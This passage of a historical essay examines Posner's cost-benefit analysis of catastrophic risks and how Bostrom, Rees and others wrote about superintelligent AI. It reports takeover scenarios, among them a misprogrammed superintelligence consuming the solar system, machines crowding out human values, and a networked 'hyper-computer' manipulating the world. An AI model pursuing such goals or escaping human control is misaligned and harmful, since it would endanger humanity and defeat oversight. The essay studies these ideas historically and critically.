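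People already pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but Posner also cut the amount they would pay per unit of risk, by about a hundredfold once the risk fell below one in a million. Parson called this Posner's "strangest proposal". At $7 million a life, escaping a one-in-ten-million chance of death is worth 70 cents, and at $50,000 a life, half a cent. Parson doubted that any study could observe choices over such small sums, and noted that people tend to overestimate small risks that they dread or cannot control. He also argued that consistent formulas for large risks settle at a constant value of life for small ones. The formula Posner used does this because it divides the risk by a power of the chance of surviving, which is practically one when the risk is tiny. Parson conceded that a more conventional value would only strengthen Posner's case for precautions.

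About six billion people were alive in 2004. Posner doubled that number to twelve billion as a crude allowance for future generations and valued each life at $50,000, which put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion.

He doubled the population because the usual way of valuing the future gave absurd results. Economists discount future costs, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar now, because money can earn interest. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. Counting every future person equally is also difficult. Posner cited an estimate that 100 quadrillion people could live before the sun destroys the Earth. At $50,000 each, even a one-in-ten-million yearly risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of $500 trillion a year, several times everything the world produces. *How much should governments pay to prevent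 catastrophes* also objects to basing policy on the value of the far future, and argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies many precautions. The only justification for doubling the population is that it avoids both extremes, and Posner admitted that he did not know how much we should care about remote descendants.

Stone's more basic objection was that if everybody died at once and without warning, there would arguably be no loss, because nobody would be left to bear it. But Posner's figure is based on what living people would pay beforehand to avoid a risk, so it doesn't depend on anyone surviving.

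### Asteroids and the Brookhaven collider

Posner's clearest result was for asteroids. A British task force had put the yearly chance of a strike that kills 1.5 billion people at one in 250,000. Posner thought this risk too large for the $50,000 figure, so he valued each life at $2 million. The loss would then be $3 quadrillion, and the expected loss $12 billion a year. NASA was spending about $3.9 million a year on cataloguing nearby asteroids, roughly one three-thousandth of the expected loss. Bailey reported much longer odds from Posner's Washington talk, between one in 50 million and one in 100 million, which match Parson's figures for an asteroid large enough to kill nearly everyone. Even at those odds, the expected loss is at least $30 million a year.

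Under Posner's two values of life, the death of a quarter of humanity costs $3 quadrillion and the death of all of it costs $600 trillion, a fifth as much. The method therefore favours precautions against large but survivable disasters over precautions against extinction, the opposite of what most people who worry about extinction would want.

For the particle collider at Brookhaven, Posner compared the benefits of the research with its costs over ten years, discounting both at 3 percent. He assumed a one-in-ten-million chance each year that the machine would destroy the Earth. Multiplying that chance by $600 trillion gives an expected cost of $60 million a year.

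| Item | Value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Benefits of the research, $250 million a year | $2.1 billion |
| Construction | −$0.6 billion |
| Operation, $130 million a year | −$1.1 billion |
| Risk of extinction, $60 million a year | −$0.5 billion |
| Net result | −$0.1 billion |

Posner calculated that the collider would have been worth $400 million more than it cost if it carried no risk, but $100 million less than it cost once the risk was included. He concluded that Brookhaven should close it, at least for a time. But the construction money was already spent, and each further year would bring $250 million in benefits for $190 million in running costs and risk. On his own figures, the collider should not have been built but was worth keeping open.

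Stone pointed out that a small change in the probability would reverse the verdict. The collider would have broken even at one in 13 million instead of one in ten million. Parson found the probability much more uncertain than this small margin. The safety teams' upper limits ran from one in 50,000 a year to one in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions, which puts the expected loss between $12 billion and $1,200 a year. Posner had picked a value between two of their estimates, one of them from an early draft that the team later revised. The benefits were just as uncertain. Posner started with $250 million a year but later said the true figure might be near zero, in which case the collider was a waste of money even if it was perfectly safe.

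Posner also argued that four years of safe operation had provided very little evidence about a risk this small. Stone correctly objected that Bayes's rule requires some reduction in the estimate, but the reduction is negligible, because four years without an accident are almost certain whether the yearly risk is zero or one in ten million. By the same reasoning, decades of harmless computers would be little evidence about a small risk from much more capable ones.

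### When nobody knows the probability

Posner had no probability for bioterrorism or abrupt global warming, so he worked backwards from what the government was spending against each. He divided that spending by the loss the danger would cause to get the yearly probability at which the spending would make sense. Parson calls this "inverse cost-benefit analysis" and traces it to a 1947 rule from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

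Posner imagined a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million and added $300 trillion for other suffering, for a total loss of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on biodefence, which would be the right amount if the yearly chance of such an attack were one in 500,000. Posner thought the real chance was much higher, so he concluded that the country was spending too little.

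In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Fischhoff called this the weakest part of the argument, asking how we can know that we are doing too little about some risks if we do not know how large they are. Posner could reply that he needed only to judge whether a risk was above or below a threshold, which is easier than estimating it. That reply works when the risk is far from the threshold and the threshold is reliable. Bailey questioned the threshold, because intelligence work, military operations and medical research also protect against an attack. He guessed that, with those counted, the country was already insuring itself against a yearly chance of between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

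Parson objected that the total size of a risk does not determine how much to spend on it. The right amount is zero if nothing can reduce the risk, and only the price of the measure if a cheap one can remove it altogether. He accepted the method as a rough guide where the numbers are very far apart, but the numbers for abrupt warming were not. Posner's figures implied a yearly chance of about one in 39,000, which an arithmetic error in the book turned into one in 388,000. When Parson corrected the spending figure and moved the disaster a few decades into the future, the implied chance was about one in 10,000. That was close to his own estimate of the real risk, so spending might already have been about right.

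For uncertain cases, Posner also used what he called the "tolerable windows" approach, which means looking for a range of spending that is neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive. He applied it to a planned upgrade that would make Brookhaven's collisions up to forty times as frequent, and recommended delaying the upgrade so that physicists could study the danger further.

Some critics thought these admissions of ignorance undermined the whole method. In a review presented in Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling said the book could be split into a very fine one on catastrophic risk and a disappointing one in which Posner clings to cost-benefit analysis. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) accused him of giving up the method altogether, because when someone in an online discussion suggested that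 cars were a greater danger than terrorists, he asked how they could know that. This was less of a reversal than the blog claimed, since Posner had already written in the book that nobody could attach a probability to abrupt warming.

### An illustrative sum for AI

Posner published no calculation for superintelligent machines, so the probability used here is invented for illustration. If machines had a one-in-ten-million chance each year of causing human extinction, Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction would give an expected loss of $60 million a year, the same as for the collider. A higher probability would raise the expected loss in proportion.

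| Yearly chance that machines cause extinction | Expected yearly loss at $50,000 a life | Expected yearly loss at $2 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $60 million | $2.4 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $600 million | $24 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $6 billion | $240 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $60 billion | $2.4 trillion |

The last column uses the value of life from the asteroid case. Posner would presumably have switched to a similar value once the risk rose above one in a million. A hundredfold increase in the probability, from one in ten million to one in 100,000, would then have raised his expected loss four-thousandfold.

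A worried person might have used Leslie's numbers to choose a starting point on this scale. If computers accounted for a tenth of his original 5 percent risk over five centuries, the yearly risk from them would average one in 100,000. Even at the lower value of life, the expected loss would be $6 billion a year.

The top row gives no reason to stop research on AI. Computing was worth far more than $60 million a year in 2004, and even if the benefits of AI were only a small part of that value, they would outweigh the expected loss. But a government can take cheaper precautions than a ban. A review board that cost $10 million a year and halved the one-in-ten-million risk would prevent an expected loss of $30 million a year, so it would be well worth having.

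The sum also covers only extinction, and Posner put no price on the other fates he had imagined for people defeated by robots.

### Why Posner offered no such sum

Posner applied his method to other risks without an agreed probability, so the lack of one, though the most obvious explanation, may not be why he made no calculation for AI. Rosen notes that Posner called his own figures for the collider "arbitrary", and for bioterrorism he had no probability at all. He could have worked backwards from spending for AI too. If the world had been spending a hypothetical $1 million a year on preventing a machine takeover, that would have been the right amount for a yearly risk of one in 600 million. Anyone who thought the risk was higher would have had a reason to ask for more spending.

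A better reason for omitting the calculation is that Posner thought intelligent robots were decades away. He set grey goo aside for the same reason, arguing that there was time to learn more. He added that nanotechnologists had already issued guidelines against machines that could run on natural sources of power such as sunlight. He thought the remaining obstacle to intelligent machines was software, not hardware. Stone suspected that Posner overestimated the difficulty, and cited Moravec's forecasts and Turing's argument that a computer could reproduce anything in the brain relevant to thought.

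Discounting already accounts for how far in the future a loss is. At 3 percent a year, an expected loss of $60 million 50 years from now is worth about $14 million today, more than three times what NASA was spending on asteroids.

He may also have seen no precaution whose cost he could estimate. Brookhaven could switch off its collider, and astronomers could buy telescopes to find asteroids, but in 2004 it was far from clear what anyone should buy to make a future superintelligence safe. This is the most persuasive of the three reasons, because an estimate of expected loss is little use to a government that cannot reduce the loss. Yet it would also have excluded bioterrorism, for which Posner did do the backwards calculation. The main precautions against bioterrorism were stronger policing and limits on research, and Parson observes that Posner later dropped his framework when he weighed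 their harm to liberty.

Posner thought some dangers should be ignored. He argued that an assessment of threats needs a cutoff, below which a danger would take up more attention than it deserves, and he left out comets because only about one comes close to the Earth for every hundred asteroids that do. AI might also have fallen below the cutoff, but he could not have known that without at least a rough estimate. In *Coping with catastrophic risks* (Project Syndicate), he wrote that the unlikelihood of a catastrophe does not rationally justify ignoring it. *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Resources for the Future, 2005) reports that he blamed such neglect on an "imagination cost", because some hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously".

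Posner probably calculated where someone else had supplied a number to start from. He had the task force's odds for asteroids, the physicists' limits on the risk for the collider, and a federal budget for bioterrorism and global warming. For AI he had only dates when a machine might arrive, with no estimate of how likely it was to kill anyone.

### Numbers and politics

Rosen asked what Posner's elaborate calculations were for if the figures in them were arbitrary. Posner had suggested leaving out the price of human life and simply telling Congress that closing the collider would remove a one-in-ten-million chance of a world-destroying accident but give up benefits worth $2.1 billion. Rosen replied that people disagree about what matters in a risk. Some look mainly at how likely it is, others at how bad it would be or whether it would harm children, and he thought only politics could settle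 such differences. But he also praised civil libertarians for defeating a plan to search airline passengers' records for terrorists. They had argued, from a rough calculation, that a 1 percent error rate would wrongly flag three million of 300 million travellers.

Parson agreed with Rosen about the collider, where he thought the real choice was between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge. He found cost-benefit analysis more suitable for asteroids and climate change, where the problem is to buy safety at a reasonable price. AI raises both kinds of question. A government could weigh the cost of safer machines much as it weighs the cost of telescopes for finding asteroids, but whether people should build their own successors depends on what kind of future they want.

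Stone doubted that officials would follow the advice, citing a study in which water authorities had ignored economists and adopted wasteful schemes. He still thought the asteroid calculation valuable because it exposed a problem that most people would have dismissed as too improbable. A calculation for AI might have done the same. But it would not have shown how much to spend, because dangers compete for the same money. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes, even if each precaution looks worthwhile on its own.

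Posner also had a principle that did not require a probability estimate, which Parson describes as a "modest version of the precautionary principle". It holds that people in rich countries gain little happiness from becoming richer still, so further wealth is unlikely to make up for any increase in catastrophic risk that comes with it. Applied to AI, this would weigh against taking even a small risk of extinction for faster economic growth. The principle would have less force if AI cured diseases, because people value longer healthy lives more than extra consumption. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, suggests that when regulators do not know how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option", a step taken now that keeps it possible to prevent the harm later.

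### Review boards, science courts and legal training

Posner proposed a federal board for dangerous research, which could have covered AI without a cost-benefit calculation. He did so partly because he was unhappy with how Brookhaven had reviewed its collider. The laboratory had picked the four scientists who judged whether the collider was safe, and its success could arguably help all their careers. Posner wanted neutral experts to examine the planned upgrade. Researchers who assess the safety of their own intelligent machines have the same conflict of interest.

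Posner also proposed a science court, in which judges with some scientific training would volunteer for technical cases. Without a jury, the judge would discuss the evidence at a round table with scientists chosen by a neutral procedure. Such a court could have heard a dispute about a dangerous machine, but only if someone brought the case before the machine did any harm.

Finally, Posner wanted law students to show basic competence in mathematics, statistics and science. His model, in the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, was the antitrust lawyer, who is seldom an economist but knows enough economics to work with one. Stone presents the science court and the training as Posner's remedies for the risk from AI, though neither deals specifically with machines. He also finds the training an odd proposal from someone who had earlier wanted to shorten law school to two years, and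 notes that Posner did no cost-benefit analysis of it.

Other reviewers doubted that the new institutions would be impartial. Fischhoff warned that scientists, like anyone else, would prefer to write the rules for their own behaviour. Peter expected a science court to favour researchers, and pointed to evidence that special interests had captured the American court for patent appeals. Rosen thought few of the proposals had a realistic chance of adoption. Training lawyers was the easiest proposal to carry out, since law schools could begin without waiting for Congress, but it would have taken years to affect any decision about AI.

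## How researchers on AI risk used the three books

AI risk became a field of research largely through people who came from transhumanism. Of these, Nick Bostrom's use of the three books is the easiest to trace. He joined the Extropians in 1996, the year Leslie's book came out, and wrote most of his doctoral thesis on the doomsday argument.

### What Bostrom took from Leslie

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays they edited, thanked Leslie for "stimulating our interest in extreme risk many years ago". They gave no date, but Bostrom was writing about the doomsday argument by 1996 and discussing Leslie's book with Hanson by 1998, so Leslie's influence on him goes back to his time as a graduate student.

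Bostrom's interest in machines that surpass people had other sources and may be older. Khatchadourian describes a poem that Bostrom wrote in 1995, before he knew of the Extropians, about a general who oversleeps and rides after his departed army. A jet streaks overhead, and the general realises that courage is no match for machines. Later in the 1990s, Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence, for a mainly transhumanist audience. He argued that people would probably build superior artificial minds even without a guarantee that they would be harmless. Vinge had made much the same argument in 1993, so Bostrom did not need Leslie for it.

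According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom's thesis baffled his advisers, who mostly left him alone. Leslie, an established philosopher, had just published a book on human extinction, and that academic precedent probably helped Bostrom.

### Superintelligence in the 2002 paper

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) cited only Leslie of the three authors, since Rees and Posner had not yet published their books. He called Leslie's book "excellent", recommended its first two chapters for more detail on several hazards, and thanked Leslie for comments on the paper. He also used the book as a source on plutonium stocks, past mass extinctions, the doomsday argument and the ethics of extinction.

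On superintelligence, Bostrom cited three works by Moravec and one each by Vinge, Kurzweil, Hanson's group and himself, but he did not cite Leslie's book. For further analysis he referred readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and former Extropian who was working on how to make a superintelligence friendly to people. Bostrom recommended the chapters that contain Leslie's pages on computers, but he evidently did not think those pages added anything to what the futurists had written.

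Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach posthumanity, his term for a society of beings greatly enhanced by technology. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that achieves only a small part of what is possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that gradually loses whatever we value. He ranked the risks within each group roughly by probability.

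Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth of the eleven bangs, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He ranked it above engineered disease, grey goo, physics accidents and asteroids. Leslie also listed computers fourth among his nine man-made hazards, but that list does not seem to be a ranking.

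Machine minds appear more often in Bostrom's list than in Leslie's. Leslie gave computers one entry among 23 hazards. Bostrom's first shriek was a human mind copied into a computer, which then improves itself until it can dominate everyone else. Superintelligence appeared again as the second, and the third was a repressive world government, which a small group might establish by controlling the first superintelligence. In his main whimper, machine minds copy and modify themselves so fast that the most efficient competitors crowd out everything we care about.

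Leslie had worried about weapons computers, failing networks and researchers who thought machines ought to replace us, while Bostrom worried about a programming mistake. Somebody might give a superintelligence the wrong goal, or treat a means as the final goal. In his example, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody in this example wants to replace humanity, and the outcome is the same whether or not the machine is conscious.

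In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that robots of roughly human ability were extremely unlikely to exterminate us in a conventional war, the version of the danger most familiar from the mass media. He suspected people of a "good-story bias", which makes a dramatic plot seem more probable than a dull one, and noted that hardly any films show humanity simply dying out without warning. Posner's robot scenario, published two years later with a comparison to *The Matrix*, is the kind of story Bostrom had in mind. Posner's robots surpass human intelligence before they turn on us, so Bostrom's judgment does not apply to them, but the bias would still be a reason to distrust the vivid details.

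Bostrom also hoped for more from superintelligence than Leslie did. He wanted governments to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, including superintelligence. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could then advise them on policy and help build defences against nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to make superintelligence safer. Moravec had made a similar case in 1988. The argument works only if the first superintelligence is safe, because one with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

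Transhumanism also shaped Bostrom's definition of disaster. If technical difficulties kept people from ever becoming posthuman, he would count that as a "crunch", a kind of existential catastrophe, however long humanity survived. Leslie wrote about the end of the human race, and by his standards a long and happy future for ordinary people would have been a success.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. This is close to Leslie's 30 percent, but he reached it differently. He thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory but that its conditions did not hold in our case. He relied instead on his survey of the separate hazards and on indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of civilisations elsewhere, which might mean that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. He did not show how he got from this evidence to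 25 percent, and called the figure his "subjective opinion". He added that even a 1 percent chance would deserve serious attention, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks.

### "Three serious books and one major paper"

In *The Future of Humanity*, published in a 2009 reference work on the philosophy of technology, Bostrom wrote that recent years had seen "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk. The books were by Leslie, Rees and Posner, and the paper was his own. He set their estimates side by side, but the estimates measure different things.

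| Author | What the estimate covers | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Human extinction | Five centuries | 30% |
| Rees | Civilisation failing to survive, or a setback as bad as nuclear war | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Posner | Catastrophic risk in general | None given | "Significant" |
| Bostrom | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | None given in 2002 | At least 25% |

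Bostrom's summary made the estimates look more alike than they were. He described Rees's figure as the odds "that we shall survive", although Rees had been talking about civilisation. In 2009 he also said that his own estimate referred to disaster "in this century", but the sentence in the 2002 paper has no time limit, and the next paragraph discusses risks over "a couple of centuries or less".

He did warn readers against giving the agreement too much weight. People who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them, so the alarm might reflect who chose to publish. He still found it unsettling that those who had studied the subject seemed to agree. He did not mention that the four had influenced one another. Rees had evidently read Leslie, Leslie had commented on Bostrom's paper, and Bostrom had taken up the subject partly because of Leslie.

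The list probably helped the standing of AI risk, but only indirectly, because Leslie, Rees and Posner made existential risk in general a more respectable subject. Bostrom introduced Rees as president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and Posner as an eminent legal scholar. In the next paragraph he named superintelligent machines among the most severe risks of the century, along with new viruses and nanotechnology, and cited Yudkowsky. Later he cited Vinge and Moravec. Someone reading quickly could easily have thought that Leslie, Rees and Posner endorsed the worry about AI, though Bostrom never claimed they did. Leslie and Rees had given intelligent machines a few pages, and Posner had thought them decades away.

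### The 2008 volume

Bostrom and the Belgrade astrophysicist Ćirković had conceived their collection in Oxford in 2004, the year Posner's book came out. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, lists twenty-six contributors and 576 pages for the book. Rees wrote the foreword and Posner wrote a chapter on public policy. Leslie appears in the acknowledgements and in a passing reference to the doomsday argument, which the editors call "of disputed validity". The editors also thank Joy for useful discussions.

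Rees devoted most of his foreword to nuclear weapons, climate change, the loss of species, and biological attacks by individuals or small groups. After saying that new drugs and implants might alter human character, he asked, "And what about Artificial Intelligence?" He answered with Good's line that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans need ever make, again without Good's proviso. He added that we should keep our minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

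This is friendlier than Rees had been in 2003, when he compared belief in the singularity to belief in the rapture, but it still contains no argument about what such a machine might do. Rees also admitted that he had once thought speculation about the distant future irrelevant to practical policy but had changed his mind. He recommended being as prudent about catastrophic risks as people are when they buy insurance. He thought this would show that some of the book's scenarios deserved more attention, but did not say whether AI was one of them.

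Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, did not mention AI. He discussed tsunamis, asteroids, bioterrorism, particle accelerators and global warming, and repeated several calculations from his 2004 book. He quoted Rees's book at some length on the danger from strangelets, so he had read it by then, presumably including the pages on superintelligence.

Posner's chapter nevertheless contains an argument that would apply well to AI. He asked whether a government that is unsure about global warming should act at once or wait for better evidence. In his example, there is a 70 percent chance that warming will cause a loss of $1 trillion in 2024. Emission controls costing $500 billion would prevent the loss even if the government waited until 2014 to impose them, and by then it would know whether it needed them. Waiting is cheaper, because the money is spent later and perhaps not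 at all. At Posner's discount rate of 3 percent, the expected cost of waiting is about $260 billion. (He gave $297.5 billion because of a discounting error.) But if spending $100 billion now on better technology would halve the later bill, it would save about $130 billion on average, so it would be worthwhile even though the government may never need the technology.

Early research on making AI safe could be a purchase of the same kind. Posner added that if disaster might strike before the evidence arrived, there would be a case for strong measures sooner. Yudkowsky's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, describes such a danger. According to the editors' summary, he argued that radical superintelligence might emerge very suddenly, even if machines took a long time to reach human level. He said its makers might fail by choosing a goal that sounds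 good but turns out to be worthless, or by choosing a good goal but not building it into the machine correctly. He concluded that people must learn how to make a superintelligence friendly before they learn how to make one.

The editors summarised both chapters, but they did not connect Posner's method for deciding when to pay for a precaution early with the danger Yudkowsky described, which might require early precautions.

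The editors gave the strongest endorsement of AI as a subject. They thought that machines exceeding the human brain could, in the long term, be one of the main challenges to humanity's future, and arguably "the main challenge". They conceded, however, that AI was not an imminent risk, nor as uncontroversially serious as pandemics. They also defended including risks for which nobody has good data. Studying only the risks that rigorous methods can measure would be "misplaced scientism", they wrote, because it would leave out many of the largest. This is a fair criticism of Posner's practice of mostly calculating where others had supplied him with numbers, though they did not direct it at him.

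Bostrom and Ćirković warned readers not to judge how seriously they took a risk by the number of pages it got. Some small risks got a whole chapter because the methods for studying them were instructive. The same caution applies to the earlier books. Rees's and Posner's long discussions of the particle collider show that each thought he could say something useful about it, but do not prove that he feared it more than AI.

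Bostrom then began his own broad survey of existential risks, like those Leslie, Rees and Posner had written. It had chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom came to find many of these topics less compelling, while the chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into a new file. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on AI risk and the bestseller that brought the subject to a wide public.

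### Where historians place the books

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history that runs to 2020, is the fullest account of how the field developed. Beard and Torres date existential risk studies, as a unified field, to Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide it into three waves. The first was transhumanist. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. The most recent draws on disaster studies and environmental science. They name Leslie and Rees as the most notable of the earlier contributors.

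Beard and Torres describe Rees as the last in a long line of "concerned scientists" who warned the public about their own discoveries, among them Albert Einstein on nuclear weapons and Carl Sagan on nuclear winter. They credit his book with attracting attention to the subject but think his 50 percent estimate has little scientific value. They discuss Leslie separately, alongside Bostrom, as a source of two of the first wave's methods, the doomsday argument and the practice of studying risks one cause at a time. They do not mention Posner in their account of either the scientists or the first wave.

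Beard and Torres give two reasons for starting with Bostrom. The first is that he considered existential risk as a whole, whereas earlier writers tended to look at particular threats. This does not fit Leslie, who had surveyed 23 hazards and estimated their total risk six years before Bostrom, or Isaac Asimov, whose *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) they themselves describe as the first non-fiction book on the subject. The second, stronger reason is that Bostrom changed the subject from extinction to anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential, and much later research adopted his definition. Someone who thinks the survey of hazards matters more than the definition could just as well start with Leslie.

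On their account, the three books also had little influence on the later priority given to AI. Effective altruists compared causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one was. Many chose the problem of controlling a superintelligence because few people were working on it and extra money might achieve a lot. They did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. Comparing causes this way answers Parson's objection to Posner that the size of a risk does not by itself show how much to spend on it.

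*A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) begins instead with the nuclear bomb. It follows people who tried to avert nuclear war, environmental breakdown and dangerous technologies over the previous seventy-five years. Beard and Bronson hope to help readers "turn back the hands of the Doomsday Clock", which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster. Beard is an author of both histories, so the difference between them reflects their subjects more than any disagreement. One is about an academic field and the other is about efforts to prevent catastrophe.

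Rees's own writing supports the second version. He opened his 2008 foreword with a lecture by H. G. Wells on how the human race might end, then discussed the founding of the *Bulletin* by physicists in Chicago and the dangers of the Cold War. He did not mention transhumanism. The foreword is good evidence of which tradition he thought he belonged to, but not of where he found his material on AI, which came from the futurists.

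The three books are recent additions to a subject that the historian Thomas Moynihan traces back further still, to the Enlightenment. In *X-Risk* (2020) he argues that people first understood then that humanity could disappear for good. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a summary published with a podcast interview, calls this a "turning point in the history of ideas". Beard and Torres, who refer readers to Moynihan's work, explain why the idea came so late. Scientists first had to accept that species can die out, and then that human beings are part of nature. Religious beliefs about the end of the world also had to weaken. Until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists did not agree on anything that could kill everybody, apart from the eventual running down of the universe.

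The worry about AI in particular may also have come from science fiction. Beard and Torres trace the idea that machines with the wrong values might cause human extinction to Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which appeared almost fifty years before Leslie's book and four years before Turing's radio talk. The story's early date does not show that it had any influence, however, and Bostrom's 2002 passage on superintelligence cites no fiction.

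These disagreements matter because critics of the field cite its origins in arguing against it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) argues that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. On that approach, the worst thing about a catastrophe is the loss of enormous future value, a view that rests on transhumanist and utilitarian assumptions that most people do not share. Two of the three books only partly avoid those assumptions. Leslie was no transhumanist, but he believed that the good lives of future beings matter enormously, and Rees wanted to protect a post-human future. Posner, who did not want people to become near-gods, departs from the assumptions most clearly.

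## What the three authors later said about AI

In his 2003 book, Martin Rees spent a few pages on superintelligent machines and compared belief in the singularity to a religious hope. In 2012 he helped to found a Cambridge research centre whose main subjects include AI, but in much of what he has said since, he has still treated engineered disease as the nearer danger.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

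Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype. Its history goes back to a taxi ride that Price and Tallinn shared in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Heart disease and cancer each cause roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so this was an unusually high estimate. None of the three books had put a number on the risk from machines. Price's story suggests that much of the alarm about AI came from Tallinn. Rees had been warning about catastrophes for a decade, but mostly about biological ones.

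Rees gave his view of robots in the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, a 2013 interview with him and two colleagues. He left worrying about the singularity to the futurologists who believed in it. He was more concerned that people increasingly depend on computer networks, which might come to behave like a single brain "with a mind of its own" and with goals contrary to human welfare. This combines two dangers that he later separated, that a network fails and that it acts against us. He wanted robots to remain "idiot savants", far better than people at calculating but unable to outwit them.

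Rees did not explain how anyone could hold robots at that level, and he did not answer Vinge's 1993 argument that competition would favour whoever built the less restricted machine. He did not expect the limit to last, since he thought robots with superhuman intellect would exist "within a few centuries". He also asked whether people would owe such robots anything, and whether we should worry if they were "underemployed, frustrated, or bored". The interview was about robots, so he did not compare them with disease, but he took control more seriously than he had in 2003.

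His colleagues were no more alarmed. Daniel Wolpert, an engineer who studies how the brain controls movement, thought it would be "highly ambitious" to expect a machine close to human creative intelligence within fifty years, but he thought it reasonable to worry about robots that could design better robots. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson pointed out that no robot had ever risen up against people, and thought the fear of machines had more to do with people's fear of each other. She may be right about the source of the fear, but the fact that simple robots have not risen up is poor evidence about what much more capable ones would do.

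### Machine successors on Earth and in space

By 2015 Rees was writing about AI with more confidence, though in an article on CSER's website that May he called scientists "rotten forecasters", often worse than writers of science fiction. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, a short essay for the website Edge, Rees (2015) wrote that the experts disagreed about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". He said few doubted that machines would surpass more and more human abilities, but the cautious, including himself, expected this to take centuries rather than decades.

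Rees's reasoning was mainly physical. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of a brain made of living tissue, and human brains may already be near the limit. Computers face no such limit and have billions of years to develop. Human thought would therefore be a brief forerunner of machine thought, most of which would take place in space, where machines would have more room to build. This argument supports a claim about the very distant future but not about the next hundred years, because a limit on brains does not show how soon anyone can write software that exceeds them.

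The essay also contains Rees's clearest description of a takeover. He asked whether a "hyper-computer" with a mind of its own might get into the internet, manipulate the rest of the world and treat human beings as an encumbrance. He then raised the happier possibility that people would merge with computers. He also imagined a machine that stayed obedient but gave its owner dominance over international finance and strategy, which he thought was only a modest step beyond what hedge funds were already doing.

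That December, *Prospect* published part of a lecture by Rees as *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (Rees, 2015), in which he ordered the dangers by when he expected them. He expected the misuse of biotechnology to be a problem within ten or fifteen years, and discussed AI under "2050 and beyond", saying that human-level AI might take decades or centuries. He praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "scary and scholarly" and reported, without taking a side, that some serious people in the field wanted guidelines, while others worried less about artificial intelligence than about natural stupidity.

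The lecture also shows why Rees could predict, without sounding afraid, that machines would probably "gain dominance on Earth". He argued that climate change, environmental damage and the side effects of new technology could cause terrible setbacks but "wouldn't wipe us all out". His example of what could destroy all life was a particle accelerator, as it had been in 2003. He thought the public might fairly demand that the chance of such an accident be below one in a billion, or even one in a trillion. With about seven billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone still amounts to seven expected deaths. He admitted he would feel uneasy assuring a congressional committee that his chance of being wrong was so small.

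Nobody could have given that assurance about superintelligence in 2015, and Rees did not ask for it, perhaps because of the ethics he set out. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he compared a disaster that kills 90 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Many people think the second is incomparably worse, because it also prevents trillions of future lives and what Rees called "an open-ended post-human future". As in 2003, he could count machine successors as part of that future.

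In *On the Future* (2018), Rees added that the machines' future would be bleak if they were "zombies", with no experiences, but that he saw no reason not to welcome their supremacy if they were conscious. Leslie had applied nearly the same test in 1996. In the Edge essay, Rees had written that people would have no more reason to call an observant robot a zombie than to call one another zombies. By 2018 he was less sure. Mind Matters' *Noted Astronomer Envisions Cyborgs on Mars* (2018) reports an interview in which he doubted whether electronic minds would be self-aware. Hanson complained in Overcoming Bias that Rees should have argued with the many people who would strongly reject being ruled even by conscious machines.

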